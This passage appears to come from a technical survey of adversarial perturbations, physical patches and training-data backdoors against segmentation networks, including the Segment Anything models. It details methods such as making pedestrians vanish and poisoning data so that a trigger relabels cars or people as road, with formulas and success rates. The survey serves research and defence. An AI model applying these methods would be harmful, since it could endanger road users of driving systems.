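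At ε = 10, the attack hid 100% of person pixels in the training images and 92% in the validation images, so the misses come from overfitting. It preserved 87% of the background in the training images and 86% in the validation images, so more training data would not help much with the background. Raising ε to 20 barely changed the validation results, with 93% of person pixels hidden and 87% of the background preserved. At ε = 2, the attack hid only 34% of person pixels.

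### Damage transfers more easily than control

The patterns computed on Cityscapes also worked on CamVid without adjustment. On CamVid, 78% of pixels took the label of the false scene, and the pedestrian pattern hid 84.5% of person pixels while preserving 79.6% of the background.

Changing the network had a very different effect. When Metzen and colleagues added the false-scene pattern to the input of a PSPNet, its IoU with the true labels on Cityscapes fell from 75.8% to 8.8%, but its IoU with the false scene was only 9.5%. The attack ruined the network's predictions without making it output the attacker's scene.

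This difference makes sense because almost any large disturbance of a network's features produces wrong labels, but producing a particular label map requires a specific disturbance. Noise that makes an FCN predict "building" may make a PSPNet predict something else. Cai and colleagues' ensemble attack was also better at causing errors than at producing chosen labels. It is therefore much easier for an attacker to make an unknown driving system mislabel a scene than to make it label the road as empty.

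*SegTrans*, from October 2025, aims only at damage. Its perturbations are specific to each image, but they are meant to work on networks that the attacker can't access. At each step, the attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random rectangle in each and turns everything else black. It does this five times, with masks m₁ to m₅, and raises the summed loss:

L = Σⱼ CE(f((x + δ) ⊙ mⱼ), y)

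CE is cross-entropy, f is the surrogate network and ⊙ is pixel-wise multiplication. The masks hide much of the scene's context and give the surrogate a different input each time.

*SegTrans* cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone from 75.62% to 13.02% on VOC, using a budget of 8/255 and an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone as the surrogate. Plain PGD cut it to 37.69%, and Cai and colleagues' attack cut it to 25.71%. On Cityscapes, the victim's clean mIoU was 64.12%, which *SegTrans* cut to 3.53%, PGD to 19.76%, and Cai and colleagues' attack to 10.25%. The comparison lists only one surrogate for each test, so it may understate Cai and colleagues' attack, which benefits from several surrogates and from queries.

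*SegTrans* also reports that the choice of surrogate has little impact, but its results contradict this. The table gives the mIoU after attacks on one victim, a PSPNet with a ResNet-101 backbone that scored 77.97% on clean VOC images.

| Surrogate design | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 42.60 | 13.90 | 1.05 |
| PSPNet | 45.86 | 17.13 | 10.04 |
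| DeepLabV1 | 42.70 | 15.96 | 0.81 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 46.10 | 17.81 | 6.58 |

The surrogate's backbone matters far more than its segmentation design, as it did for Dense Adversary Generation in 2017. When the victim was a PSPNet, another PSPNet with the same backbone was a worse surrogate than an FCN or DeepLabV1 with that backbone. An attacker who guesses the backbone correctly therefore doesn't need to know the rest of the network.

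Part of *SegTrans*'s improvement over PGD may come from stronger noise. Both attacks had the same limit of 8 levels per colour value, but the paper's image-quality scores correspond to a typical change of about 7.5 levels for *SegTrans* and 3.3 for PGD. Two rival attacks with nearly as much noise as *SegTrans* also transferred better than PGD, although neither matched *SegTrans*.

### Generators and attacks without data

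Chen and colleagues' generator network produces a new perturbation for each image. A generator can instead take fixed random noise as input and produce a single pattern, which the attacker can train to work on every image.

Data-free attacks need no photographs from the victim's domain. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) uses the unfinished perturbation in their place. The attack draws samples from the perturbation, transforms them to improve transfer and reweights them so that no group dominates. The method was not designed specifically for segmentation, but the false street in Metzen and colleagues' noise makes the idea plausible, since it shows that a universal perturbation can contain enough recognisable structure to serve as an image.

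Attackers of segmentation models often need only a few photographs. Two of the attacks on the Segment Anything Model described below used just 100 training images each.

### Patches in driving scenes

Metzen and colleagues point out that their method doesn't directly allow an attack in the physical world, because the attacker must control the exact pixel values of the whole image. A patch avoids this requirement because it covers only a small area, such as a poster beside the road, and the attacker can give it any colours.

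In *OmniPatch*, Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained one patch to work on both convolutional networks and transformers. They started with a SegFormer alone, reasoning that attention spreads a patch's influence across the image. They then added PIDNet-S, a small convolutional network built for speed, and rewarded changes to the patch that pushed both networks' losses in the same direction. During training they randomly varied the patch's size, angle and position to imitate the changes a real camera would produce.

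The patch measures 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of a full-size Cityscapes image. The table gives mIoU in per cent. The training used SegFormer and PIDNet-S, so only the results on the other four networks measure transfer.

| Network | Clean | Random patch | *OmniPatch* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S (used in training) | 86.95 | 86.51 | 72.99 |
| SegFormer (used in training) | 74.34 | 74.31 | 67.77 |
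| PIDNet-M | 86.81 | 86.18 | 73.93 |
| PIDNet-L | 90.35 | 89.96 | 75.30 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.49 | 70.57 | 64.10 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.08 | 68.45 | 60.36 |

The random patch lowers mIoU by less than one point, so covering part of the scene causes very little of the damage. Training on two kinds of network also seems to matter. In 2025, Shekhar and colleagues trained a patch on PIDNet-S alone. It lowered that network's mIoU to 77.91% but left PIDNet-M at 86.15%, no worse than with random colours.

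A patch is still much weaker than noise over the whole image. The four unseen networks lost 7 to 15 points but kept most of their accuracy. In Aggarwal and colleagues' example images, the errors cluster around the patch. Those errors could be dangerous if the patch is close to a pedestrian, but mIoU over the whole scene doesn't measure that danger.

These tests were entirely digital. The procedure also placed the patch separately in each image, in an area near poles where the SegFormer surrogate was least certain, whereas a printed patch would stay in one place as the car moved. Aggarwal and colleagues cite earlier work on real-world patches by Nesti and colleagues (2022) and Rossolini and colleagues (2023), but say research on deployable patches is scarce. They say their own patch is visually obtrusive and still needs to be tested physically and in varied weather and light.

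### One pattern against the Segment Anything Model

SAM's output depends on the user's prompt as well as the image, so a universal perturbation has to work for every object a user might click on. SAM is also public, so an attacker can compute the gradients of the exact model that other people use. The attacks in this section leave the model unchanged, unlike the backdoors that an attacker can plant in SAM through training data.

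Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, found that the usual approach of attacking SAM's output on each image worked for image-specific perturbations but failed for universal ones. They instead used contrastive learning, which trains a model by comparing matching and non-matching examples. Their method compares the perturbation with altered copies of itself, which count as matches, and with non-matching examples. This centres the optimisation on the perturbation rather than on any particular image.

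*DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024) also targets SAM's output but uses a different objective. For each training image, the attack gives SAM ten random prompts and merges the resulting masks into one map of the main objects. SAM assigns each pixel a score, positive inside the outlined object and negative outside it. The attack pushes positive scores down and negative scores up. It also alters the image's fine texture and limits changes to its broad shapes, because earlier research found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

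The researchers made the pattern from 100 images, with a budget of 10/255, and tested it on 2,000 others. SAM doesn't assign classes, so mIoU here is the average overlap between its outlines and the true ones, in per cent. SA-1B is SAM's training set, and MS-COCO is a large set of everyday photographs.

| Test images | One point, clean | One point, attacked | One box, clean | One box, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
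| ADE20K | 65.39 | 0.43 | 74.59 | 4.87 |
| MS-COCO | 62.79 | 1.16 | 79.00 | 2.97 |
| Cityscapes | 50.70 | 0.07 | 64.60 | 0.33 |
| SA-1B | 77.21 | 0.14 | 89.41 | 5.19 |

A universal version of SegPGD lowered the point-prompt score on ADE20K by only 4.24 points, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that ordinary objectives fail here.

Each pattern in the table was tested on the same dataset and with the same kind of prompt used to compute it. Other combinations were weaker. With point prompts on MS-COCO, a pattern computed on Cityscapes left a score of 22.23%, while one computed on the much more varied SA-1B left 0.91%. Patterns computed with point prompts lowered the box-prompt score on MS-COCO by an average of only 22.3 points out of 79. A box shows the model where the whole object is, so the noise has more information to overcome.

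### SAM 2 and SAM 3

SAM 2 follows an object through a video after a single prompt on the first frame. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks designed for the original SAM on SAM 2 and found that they lost most of their effect. *DarkSAM* reduced SAM's mIoU by 98.25% of its original value on two video datasets, but SAM 2's by only 22.26%. Even noise of 32/255, computed on the first frame and added to every later frame, had little effect.

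SAM 2 keeps the original prompt and stores features from recent frames in a memory, which helps it recover when one frame is corrupted. The attack UAP-SAM2 therefore adds the same pattern to every frame. It trains the pattern to make objects resemble background, to move each frame's features away from their clean values, and to make the features of consecutive frames as different as possible. To make the pattern less dependent on any one prompt, the training divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

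With a perturbation limit of 10/255, UAP-SAM2 reduced the smallest SAM 2 model's average mIoU to 37.72% over three video datasets with point prompts. The strongest older attack reduced it to 49.00%, and *DarkSAM* reduced it to 58.82%. Without an attack, mIoU averaged above 76% across the models and datasets in the study.

SAM 3, released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow bus" and outlines every matching object. By November 2026, at least three teams had designed universal attacks against it. The table compares their main results.

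| Attack | Test | Budget | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCD, August 2026 | Images, text prompts | 8/255 | Mask AP | 59.43 | 18.73 |
| AdvPCS, September 2026 | Images, text, point and box prompts | 10/255 | mIoU | 81.65 | 2.49 |
| AdvPCS, September 2026 | Video, text, point and box prompts | 10/255 | mIoU | 77.74 | 18.33 |
| AUV, November 2026 | DAVIS 2017 video, mask prompts | 10/255 | J&F | 92.2 | 8.4 |

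Mask AP is average precision, which is higher when a model finds every object and fits its outline. J&F averages an overlap score and a boundary-accuracy score.

Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, designed UCD around the way SAM 3 decides whether to show an object. Its score for candidate i is

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

where σ(ℓᵢ) is the probability that this candidate matches the phrase and σ(p) is the probability that the phrase applies to anything in the image. Since σ(p) multiplies every score, lowering it should make all the objects disappear together. Wang and colleagues describe it as a new and critical weakness. Yet a version of the attack that targeted only σ(p) left mask AP at 57.34%, almost the clean score. Targeting only σ(ℓᵢ) left 37.45%, and targeting the product left 18.73%.

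UCD's effect also depends strongly on its perturbation budget, leaving 56.73% at 4/255 and 5.81% at 16/255. Without any adjustment, the 8/255 pattern reduced mask AP on the updated SAM 3.1 from 45.75% to 13.66%, though SAM 3.1 is closely related to the model the pattern was made for.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, trained the AdvPCS attack against the most resistant prompts they could find. For each object, the attack tries several phrases, points and boxes, keeps the phrase, point and box that SAM 3 responds to most strongly, and lowers the model's confidence for all three. With text prompts, the mIoU on video from SA-CO, a dataset made for SAM 3, fell from 68.48% to 0.00%. Boxes were again the most resistant, and with them the mIoU on the DAVIS videos fell only from 88.14% to 41.13%.

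Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, explain why a video model can recover from an attack that seems to have worked. An attack may empty the visible mask by pushing every pixel's score below the threshold, but the model's memory stores the scores from before the threshold is applied, and these can still show where the object is. Their attack, AUV, therefore targets the memory directly. On the first frame, it moves the stored features towards those of a frame with no object. On later frames, it makes the features computed using the memory as uniform as possible across the image, so that no location stands out.

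With mask prompts on DAVIS, AUV at least halved the score on 89.2% of the frames that SAM 3 normally tracked well, compared with 35.9% for UAP-SAM2. On average, the first such frame came 5.5% of the way through the usable frames with AUV and 52.5% with UAP-SAM2. On MOSEv2, a harder set of videos, AUV reduced J&F to 24.6, from 60.3 without the attack.

AUV adds its noise to every frame, or to every frame after a chosen point. To test what happens when the noise stops, Wang and colleagues added UCD to the first 14 frames of a 15-frame clip and scored only the clean last frame. Mask AP on that frame fell from 53.94% to 43.58%. Noise on the first frame alone lowered the score on the 14 clean frames by 4 points. Corrupted memory therefore affects later clean frames, but the attacker needs continued access to the video to keep the model failing.

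Results for the older UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3 differ sharply across the three studies. It cut the average image mIoU from 81.65% to 11.58% in the AdvPCS tests, but Wang and colleagues found that it lowered mask AP only from 59.43% to 56.82%. In Shen and colleagues' tests, it lowered the score from 92.2 to 55.4 with mask prompts and from 72.1 to 23.9 with point prompts. All three teams retrained the attack. Wang and colleagues used a smaller budget, and they trained on 100 images with two updates each, or about 200 updates. The AdvPCS image tests used 1,500 frames for 15 rounds, which is about 22,500 updates if each frame counts as one. UAP-SAM2 may have looked weak in Wang and colleagues' tests largely because it had little training, although the prompts and accuracy measures also differed.

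Simple defences have not restored SAM 3's accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried combining results from several phrasings of the same prompt, but this lowered mask AP on clean images to 16.55%. Retraining the final layers on a mixture of clean and attacked images kept clean AP at 60.62%, but the original UCD pattern still reduced it to 20.84%. A new pattern computed against the retrained model reduced it only to 32.28%. An attack that adapts to the defence should do at least as well as one that doesn't, so the new pattern was clearly not the strongest available, and 20.84% is the better estimate of what the defence achieves.

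## Backdoors planted through poisoned training images

A backdoor attacker poisons the training data so that the network learns to link a trigger to the wrong label. The trigger can be as crude as a black line or a printed cartoon because, unlike the inputs used in the attacks described so far, it doesn't have to exploit an existing weakness in a trained network. Early backdoor attacks placed the trigger at the edge of the image, while later ones placed it within the scene and then on single objects.

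### How the poisoning works

The attacker adds the trigger to some training images that contain the victim class, changes the victim pixels in their label maps to the target class, and mixes these images with the clean ones. The developer then trains the network as usual. The training loss now has two parts, where x′ is an image with the trigger and y′ is its altered label map:

L = Σ(clean images) CE(f(x), y) + Σ(triggered images) CE(f(x′), y′)

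If the attack relabels cars as road, the first sum is lowest when the network labels cars as cars, and the second is lowest when it labels them as road. Only the trigger reliably separates the two groups of images, so a network that detects it can keep both sums low. At a very low poisoning rate, the second sum is small, and the network may never learn to associate the trigger with the road label.

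Li and colleagues describe the relabelling with a K × K table of zeros and ones, where K is the number of classes. Each row has a single 1, and a 1 in row i and column j relabels class i as class j. If every 1 is on the diagonal, the label map is unchanged. Moving one of them off the diagonal relabels a single class, and moving them all into one column gives every pixel the same label.

The trigger is usually a visible pattern or object, although some attacks on medical images alter the image's frequencies instead.

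### The first triggers

The hidden backdoor attack (HBA) of Li and colleagues used a black line eight pixels wide at the top of the image as its trigger. They also tried triggers already in the scene, such as a wall or grass. With these, the attacker edits only the label maps of images that contain the trigger.

They tested both kinds of trigger on ADE20K with DeepLabV3, DenseASPP and DANet. The table gives the range of attack success rate (ASR) across the three networks. ASR here is the share of pixels with altered labels to which the network assigns the attacker's label.

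| Relabelling rule | Poisoning rate | ASR, black line | ASR, natural object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map becomes one fixed road scene | about 10% | 96.9–98.8% | 63.3–70.2% |
| Every pixel becomes wall | 10% | 99.2–99.8% | 50.9–71.6% |
| Person becomes palm tree | nearly 20% | 77.9–83.2% | 71.9–76.1% |

With the black line, relabelling a single class was harder than replacing the whole map, even with more poisoned images. That makes sense, because a network that replaces the whole map only has to detect the line, while one that relabels people also has to locate them and leave the rest of its output unchanged. With natural triggers, the single-class attack instead had the highest ASR, perhaps because it used about twice as many poisoned images.

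The person-to-palm attack with the black line did not reduce clean accuracy. The backdoored DeepLabV3 had a CBA of 36.0%, compared with 35.3% for a network without the backdoor. Li and colleagues do not report PBA. Their nearest measure, pixel accuracy over the whole triggered image against the attacker's label map, was 74.2% to 76.8%.

Natural triggers leave no edit in the photograph for anyone to spot. However, the attacker loses control over when the backdoor fires. If the trigger is a wall, for example, any ordinary picture of a wall can set it off. This probably explains part of the damage to clean accuracy. DeepLabV3's CBA fell to 32.1% in the attack that made the model label every pixel as wall whenever the image contained one.

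In both versions of HBA, the attacker fixes the victim class before training. Mao and colleagues removed this restriction in 2023 with the object-free backdoor attack (OFBA), which puts a grid-shaped patch on the object itself. Brosch and Maag explain in *RePAIR* (2026) that the poisoned images vary the victim class and the position of the patch but keep one target class. The attacker can then choose a victim after training by placing the patch on it.

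That flexibility seems to make the backdoor harder to learn, possibly because the poisoned examples are spread over several victim classes, so each class has fewer of them. Lan and colleagues tested OFBA on Cityscapes with DeepLabV3 at a stated poisoning rate of 10% and reported an ASR of 60.08%, a CBA of 73.14% and a PBA of 71.11%. Brosch and Maag, also at 10%, got an ASR of 60.83% on DeepLabV3+ and 45.32% on SegFormer.

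### Triggers placed away from the victim

An attacker who wants cars to disappear from a street scene can't put a sticker on every car, but could put up a poster nearby. The influencer backdoor attack (IBA) of Lan and colleagues therefore places the trigger on objects other than the ones it targets. Their trigger was a Hello Kitty picture of 55 by 55 pixels, about 0.6% of a Cityscapes image shrunk to 1024 by 512. In each poisoned training image, the basic version puts the picture at a random place inside an object that isn't a car and relabels the cars as road.

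They then tried two changes to the poisoned data. The first, nearest neighbour injection, puts the trigger as close to the victim as possible. The distance is measured from the centre of the trigger, c, to the closest victim pixel:

d = min over victim pixels p of ‖c − p‖₂

On Cityscapes, the method allows distances of up to 60 pixels and picks the smallest.

The second change, pixel random labelling, leaves the trigger in a random place but relabels 50,000 pixels outside the victim class in each poisoned image, giving each pixel a random class from those present in that image. The table shows the ASR of all three versions on DeepLabV3.

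| Poisoning rate | Basic | Nearest neighbour injection | Pixel random labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.65% | 54.89% | 66.89% |
| 5% | 62.13% | 82.45% | 92.46% |
| 10% | 72.31% | 87.06% | 95.14% |
| 20% | 93.04% | 95.46% | 96.75% |

Accuracy elsewhere stayed within about one point of the clean network's scores across the poisoning rates tested, with CBA between 72.5% and 73.5% and PBA between 70.5% and 71.5%.

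On VOC, where the attack relabelled people as background, the network seemed to learn the backdoor suddenly as the poisoning rate increased. With nearest neighbour injection, the attack success rate (ASR) on DeepLabV3 rose from 15.90% at a poisoning rate of 2% to 83.72% at 3%. At 10%, all three versions had an ASR above 94%.

Nearest neighbour injection works well only if the trigger is also close to the victim at test time. With 5% of the images poisoned, its ASR dropped from 82.45% to 45.62% when the trigger was 120 to 150 pixels away, below the basic version's 54.74%. Pixel random labelling still reached 90.75% at that distance (an appendix table gives 83.55% for the same test). Combining the two methods gave 94.18% with a nearby trigger but only 46.28% with a distant one. Lan and colleagues suspect that a network learns the link to a nearby trigger first, after which training does little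 to make it detect triggers farther away.

Why scrambled labels help is less obvious. Lan and colleagues argue that the scrambling forces the network to use more of the image when it labels each pixel. This fits their finding that the attack was weaker when they used a single fixed class, or no label, instead of random classes. Scrambling may also help simply because only triggered images have scrambled labels, so detecting the trigger helps the network predict labels all over the image, not just on cars.

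The accuracy scores don't show how easy pixel random labelling is to detect. Changing 50,000 pixels alters almost a tenth of the image, and a label map with that many random specks looks wrong at a glance. A map that neatly labels the cars as road is much easier to miss. Pixel random labelling gives the attacker a lower poisoning rate and a freer choice of position, but a simple check would catch the altered annotations.

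Trigger size also matters a lot. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the basic version had an ASR of 0.77% with a trigger 15 pixels wide, 14.02% at 30 pixels and 73.21% at 55. Triggers 105 pixels wide reached 93.57% but reduced CBA to 68.24%. The choice of picture made little difference, since two company and conference logos worked about as well as Hello Kitty.

### The printed trigger

Lan and colleagues also tested the attack outdoors. They printed the trigger on a sheet 841 mm square and placed it on roads, trees and other surfaces. They filmed each scene with and without the trigger and took 265 frames from the videos. The networks were trained on Cityscapes at a poisoning rate of 10%.

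| Version | ASR, digital trigger | ASR, printed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.31% | 60.23% |
| Nearest neighbour injection | 87.06% | 63.51% |
| Pixel random labelling | 95.14% | 64.29% |

The backdoor still works despite printing, changes of camera angle and uneven light. But the two improved versions lose almost all of their advantage, which suggests that success outdoors depends mainly on whether the network recognises the trigger at all. During training, the trigger always had the same size and appearance.

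The outdoor figures are also less precise than the digital ones. Frames from one video resemble each other, so 265 frames amount to far fewer independent tests. The reference labels were predictions from a clean DeepLabV3 rather than human annotations. Still, the cars do not seem to have disappeared when the sheet was absent, since the backdoored networks closely matched the reference labels on those frames, with an mIoU of 88% to 90%.

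### Imitating the target's surroundings

A cartoon cat pasted on a wall is a conspicuous trigger, but natural triggers had lower success rates. ConSeg, an attack by Abbasi and colleagues, tries to make natural triggers work better. Its trigger is an object from the dataset, such as a motorcycle. The attacker cuts the object out along its outline, pastes it into other images and adds its correct label to their label maps, so that each image still matches its annotation.

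The attacker then relabels pixels in two steps. The first changes the victim pixels to the target class, as usual. In the second, the attacker finds the classes that most often appear in the same images as the target. For road in Cityscapes, the top five are background, sidewalk, car, person and terrain. The attacker assigns each of these classes to four random pixels in the victim region. This step changes only 20 pixels, compared with 50,000 in pixel random labelling.

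Plain relabelling creates a false road that contradicts the usual pattern of classes, and the extra labels are meant to make it fit. In a controlled comparison by Abbasi and colleagues, the extra labels raised the attack success rate on every architecture tested. Using one to three of the classes made little difference, and most of the gain came from adding the fourth and fifth.

The ConSeg paper compares ConSeg with its own runs of IBA and of HBA with a natural trigger, all at a poisoning rate of 10%. The victim and target classes were rider and road on Cityscapes, person and sidewalk on BDD100K, and person and cat on VOC. The table shows the paper's results averaged over six combinations of network and backbone, with CBA in brackets. The paper does not report PBA.

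| Attack | Cityscapes | BDD100K | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBA, natural trigger | 84.1% (41.5%) | 80.8% (34.4%) | 85.5% (32.9%) |
| IBA | 98.5% (40.9%) | 87.7% (34.4%) | 96.0% (31.5%) |
| ConSeg | 98.1% (40.9%) | 97.6% (34.4%) | 97.7% (30.4%) |

ConSeg performs much better than the older natural trigger on all three datasets, but its advantage over IBA comes almost entirely from BDD100K. Its achievement is therefore mostly that it disguises the trigger, since a pasted motorcycle works about as well as an obvious cartoon.

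The CBA on Cityscapes is low, about 41%, probably in part because Abbasi and colleagues shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which leaves very few pixels for a distant rider.

ConSeg's success also seems to depend surprisingly little on the trigger object or its placement. On Cityscapes, the original object gave an ASR of 94.54%, and six other objects of the same class gave between 94.12% and 94.54%, even when they came from BDD100K. When the trigger was moved onto other surfaces, the ASR ranged from 89.24% on road to 95.66% on buildings. Moving it far from its training position also had little effect, though one of the distances tested had only two qualifying test images.

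Abbasi and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, and the network may have learned to respond to a whole class of object. But it may also label many riders as road when no trigger is present. Their three measures (mIoU, pixel accuracy and ASR) can't rule this out, because losing one class out of about 20 lowers mIoU by at most five points. They did not run the simple test of counting how many rider pixels become road in clean images. This test matters particularly for a motorcycle trigger, since motorcyclists always appear with a motorcycle.

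### Attacking one object in colour and thermal images

HBA, IBA and ConSeg affect every object of the victim class. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) instead targets a single car without affecting the others. It attacks networks that combine a colour image with a thermal image of the same scene, as some night-driving systems do.

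To poison an image, the attacker lists the victim objects that are more than twice as large as the trigger and picks one at random. The trigger goes at the object's centroid, in both the colour and the thermal image. Only that object's labels change:

Y′ = (1 − M) · Y + M · t

Here M is 1 on the chosen object and 0 elsewhere, and t is the target class. In an example with two cars, the one with the trigger gets the label "speed bump" and the other keeps the label "car". Each poisoned image can therefore teach the network to label a car with the trigger as a speed bump while still labeling a car next to it correctly.

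The trigger is a pair of patches, one colour and one thermal, which the attacker optimises together. The colour patch starts as random noise, and the attacker optimises it against a pretrained network until it contains strong features of the target class. This is similar to how universal perturbations are computed. The thermal patch is a black-and-white checkerboard because an attacker would have to build it from heating or cooling materials, which can't reproduce fine patterns.

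At a poisoning rate of 5%, this pair had a higher ASR than a Hello Kitty picture and its greyscale copy, even when the colour patch was blended in at only 10% strength and the thermal patch at 20%. The attacker needs more than in the earlier attacks because the optimisation uses a pretrained network and all the victim objects in the training set. A patch full of target-class features might also fool a network that has no backdoor, so the attack's success rate should be compared with that of the same patches on a clean network.

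### How BADSEG chooses a trigger and a pair of classes

BADSEG, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, covers a wider range of goals and replaces hand-picked triggers with a search. It has four coarse attack types, which differ in what the victim becomes:

- Object to object, tested by turning cars into people.
- Object to background, tested by turning cars into road.
- Background to object, tested by making cars appear on empty road.
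- Background to background, tested by turning sidewalk into road.

"Background" here means unbounded surfaces such as road and sky. Two fine types restrict when the backdoor activates. The instance-level attack affects only objects that carry the trigger, as the colour and thermal attack does. The conditional attack needs a second cue besides the trigger. The tests used the colour red, so only a red car with the trigger should be labelled as road.

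The attacker first trains the surrogate network on the images available for poisoning and a separate collection of similar images, then uses it for the rest of the preparation.

The next stage chooses the trigger's shape, size, position, number and intensity from short lists. The attacks on objects use four shapes, six sizes, three positions, five quantities and seven intensities, which gives 2,520 combinations. Training a network on each would take far too long. Gradient-based methods can't search the lists directly either, because switching from a circle to a square isn't a gradual change.

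BADSEG gets around this with a technique called Gumbel-Softmax, which temporarily replaces the choice with a mixture. Each option i on a list has a probability ξᵢ. At every step, the method draws random numbers Gᵢ from a Gumbel distribution and computes a weight for each option:

ηᵢ = exp((Gᵢ + log ξᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((Gⱼ + log ξⱼ) / τ)

The weights add up to 1, and the trigger uses the weighted average of the options. For example, if an intensity of 0.4 has a weight of 0.7 and an intensity of 0.6 has a weight of 0.3, the trigger's intensity is 0.46. The weights change smoothly with ξ, so the attacker can use gradients to find the probabilities that bring the surrogate's output closest to the desired false labels.

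The random numbers keep the search from settling too early on one option. The temperature τ starts high and falls during the search, which shifts the weights from a blend of options towards a single one. At the end, the attacker takes the most probable option from each list.

The last stage looks for classes that the network already represents in similar ways. It averages the surrogate's internal features over all the pixels of each class to get a class centre μ, then measures the distance between centres:

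d(i, j) = ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖₂

The smaller the distance between two classes, the less poisoning it should take to turn one into the other. With a ConvNeXt-T surrogate, building and vegetation were the closest pair, followed by car and road. Surrogates with different architectures ranked the pairs similarly, and the rankings from PSPNet and DeepLabV3 were almost identical, so guessing the wrong architecture wouldn't greatly change which pair an attacker chooses.

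### BADSEG's results on driving scenes

Zhang and colleagues tested the coarse attacks on BDD100K. The results match those they give elsewhere for a poisoning rate of 20%. Without a backdoor, mIoU was 63.21% for ConvNeXt-T, 58.88% for PSPNet and 60.62% for DeepLabV3.

| Attack | Network | ASR | CBA | PBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | ConvNeXt-T | 93.52% | 62.65% | 60.90% |
| Car to person | PSPNet | 90.88% | 50.53% | 48.14% |
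| Car to person | DeepLabV3 | 93.71% | 57.43% | 54.11% |
| Car to road | ConvNeXt-T | 94.28% | 63.10% | 62.83% |
| Car to road | PSPNet | 93.30% | 57.84% | 57.03% |
| Car to road | DeepLabV3 | 90.98% | 57.90% | 57.08% |
| Road to car | ConvNeXt-T | 98.35% | 62.60% | 61.59% |
| Road to car | PSPNet | 97.81% | 49.76% | 47.79% |
| Road to car | DeepLabV3 | 95.92% | 58.73% | 60.15% |
| Sidewalk to road | ConvNeXt-T | 93.15% | 62.82% | 62.81% |
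| Sidewalk to road | PSPNet | 93.16% | 49.09% | 50.33% |
| Sidewalk to road | DeepLabV3 | 90.52% | 57.43% | 57.96% |

All the attacks succeeded on more than 90% of the pixels they targeted. They reduced clean mIoU by less than one point on ConvNeXt-T and by two to three points on DeepLabV3. PSPNet lost eight to ten points in three of the four attacks, a drop that a developer who knew what score to expect would probably notice. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe the networks' usefulness as largely preserved.

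The attacks also work with less poisoning. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the four coarse attacks had ASRs between 87.94% and 93.49% on ConvNeXt-T.

Brosch and Maag provide some independent support. On Cityscapes, at a poisoning rate of 10%, they measured attack success rates of 95.49% to 97.03% for the four coarse attacks on DeepLabV3+ and 86.24% to 95.46% on SegFormer. But on ADE20K, the object-to-background attacks they tried, including BADSEG's, were too weak to be worth defending against.

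### Where BADSEG weakens

The headline figures involve cars, road and sidewalk, which are common in driving scenes. When Zhang and colleagues kept road as the target class and changed the victim class, the results on ConvNeXt-T varied much more.

| Victim class | ASR, with road as target |
|---|---|
| Car | 94.28% |
| Bicycle | 79.68% |
| Bus | 78.50% |
| Person | 74.98% |
| Truck | 72.64% |
| Rider | 40.54% |
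| Motorcycle | 40.51% |
| Train | 1.43% |

The researchers attribute the attack's failure on trains to how rarely trains appear in the dataset. An attacker can relabel only the trains in the training images, so there is less to poison when a class is rare. Pedestrians are probably the most worrying target for a driving system, and the attack failed to get about a quarter of their pixels labeled as road.

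Similarity between the victim and target classes seems to have only a minor effect on ASR. Zhang and colleagues also point out that ASR rises as the two classes become more alike in feature space, but in their other experiment, with car as the victim, changing the target made little difference. Across 11 background classes, ASR ranged from 90.58% for wall to 94.28% for road, and even the distant class sky reached 92.50%. The amount of training data for the victim class is a better explanation of the large differences in ASR.

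IBA had a similar weakness. In Lan and colleagues' tests at a 15% poisoning rate, the basic version made the model label 82.33% of car pixels as road, but only 74.75% of person pixels and 64.01% of rider pixels.

The success of the attack that makes a model label cars as road depends on where the trigger is placed. Its attack success rate was 94.28% with the trigger at the centre of the car, 88.85% at a random place on it and 70.14% outside it. The car-to-person attack was much less sensitive to position, and its success rate was still 90.20% with the trigger outside the car. This limits the practical value of the car-to-road attack, since an attacker who can't touch the car has to put the trigger outside it, where the attack is weakest.

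On large surfaces, the attack's success depends heavily on the number of triggers. A single trigger made the model label only 48.64% of sidewalk pixels as road, while five triggers raised this to 93.15% and ten to 94.88%. On a real street, an attacker would need to spread several stickers along the pavement.

The other settings hardly matter, so it is unclear what the trigger search contributes. A sensible trigger placed on the object seems to be enough. In the car-to-road tests, the four shapes differed by less than three points, and a Batman logo did slightly better than the circle the search had chosen. A somewhat larger trigger also beat the chosen size. These results contradict Zhang and colleagues' claim that the search consistently finds the best settings. The headline ASR for turning cars into people also matches the result for a circle, although the search had picked a triangle.

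BADSEG did beat HBA, OFBA and IBA when the same team reran them, though those reruns have problems of their own.

### Single objects and red cars

The instance-level attack was nearly as effective as the attack on a whole class. When the target was one car, ASR was 89.34% for changing its label to person and 90.76% for changing it to road. PBA was within two points of CBA in both cases. The other cars in the image should count towards PBA here, so the small gap suggests that most of them kept their labels.

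The conditional attack had an ASR of 95.23% to 99.21% for car to person and 89.67% to 92.04% for car to road, depending on how many of the poisoned images met the condition. ASR only counts cars that should change, so a network that responds to the trigger on any car could have scored just as well. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often blue or white cars with the trigger are still labeled as cars, which would be needed to show that the condition works.

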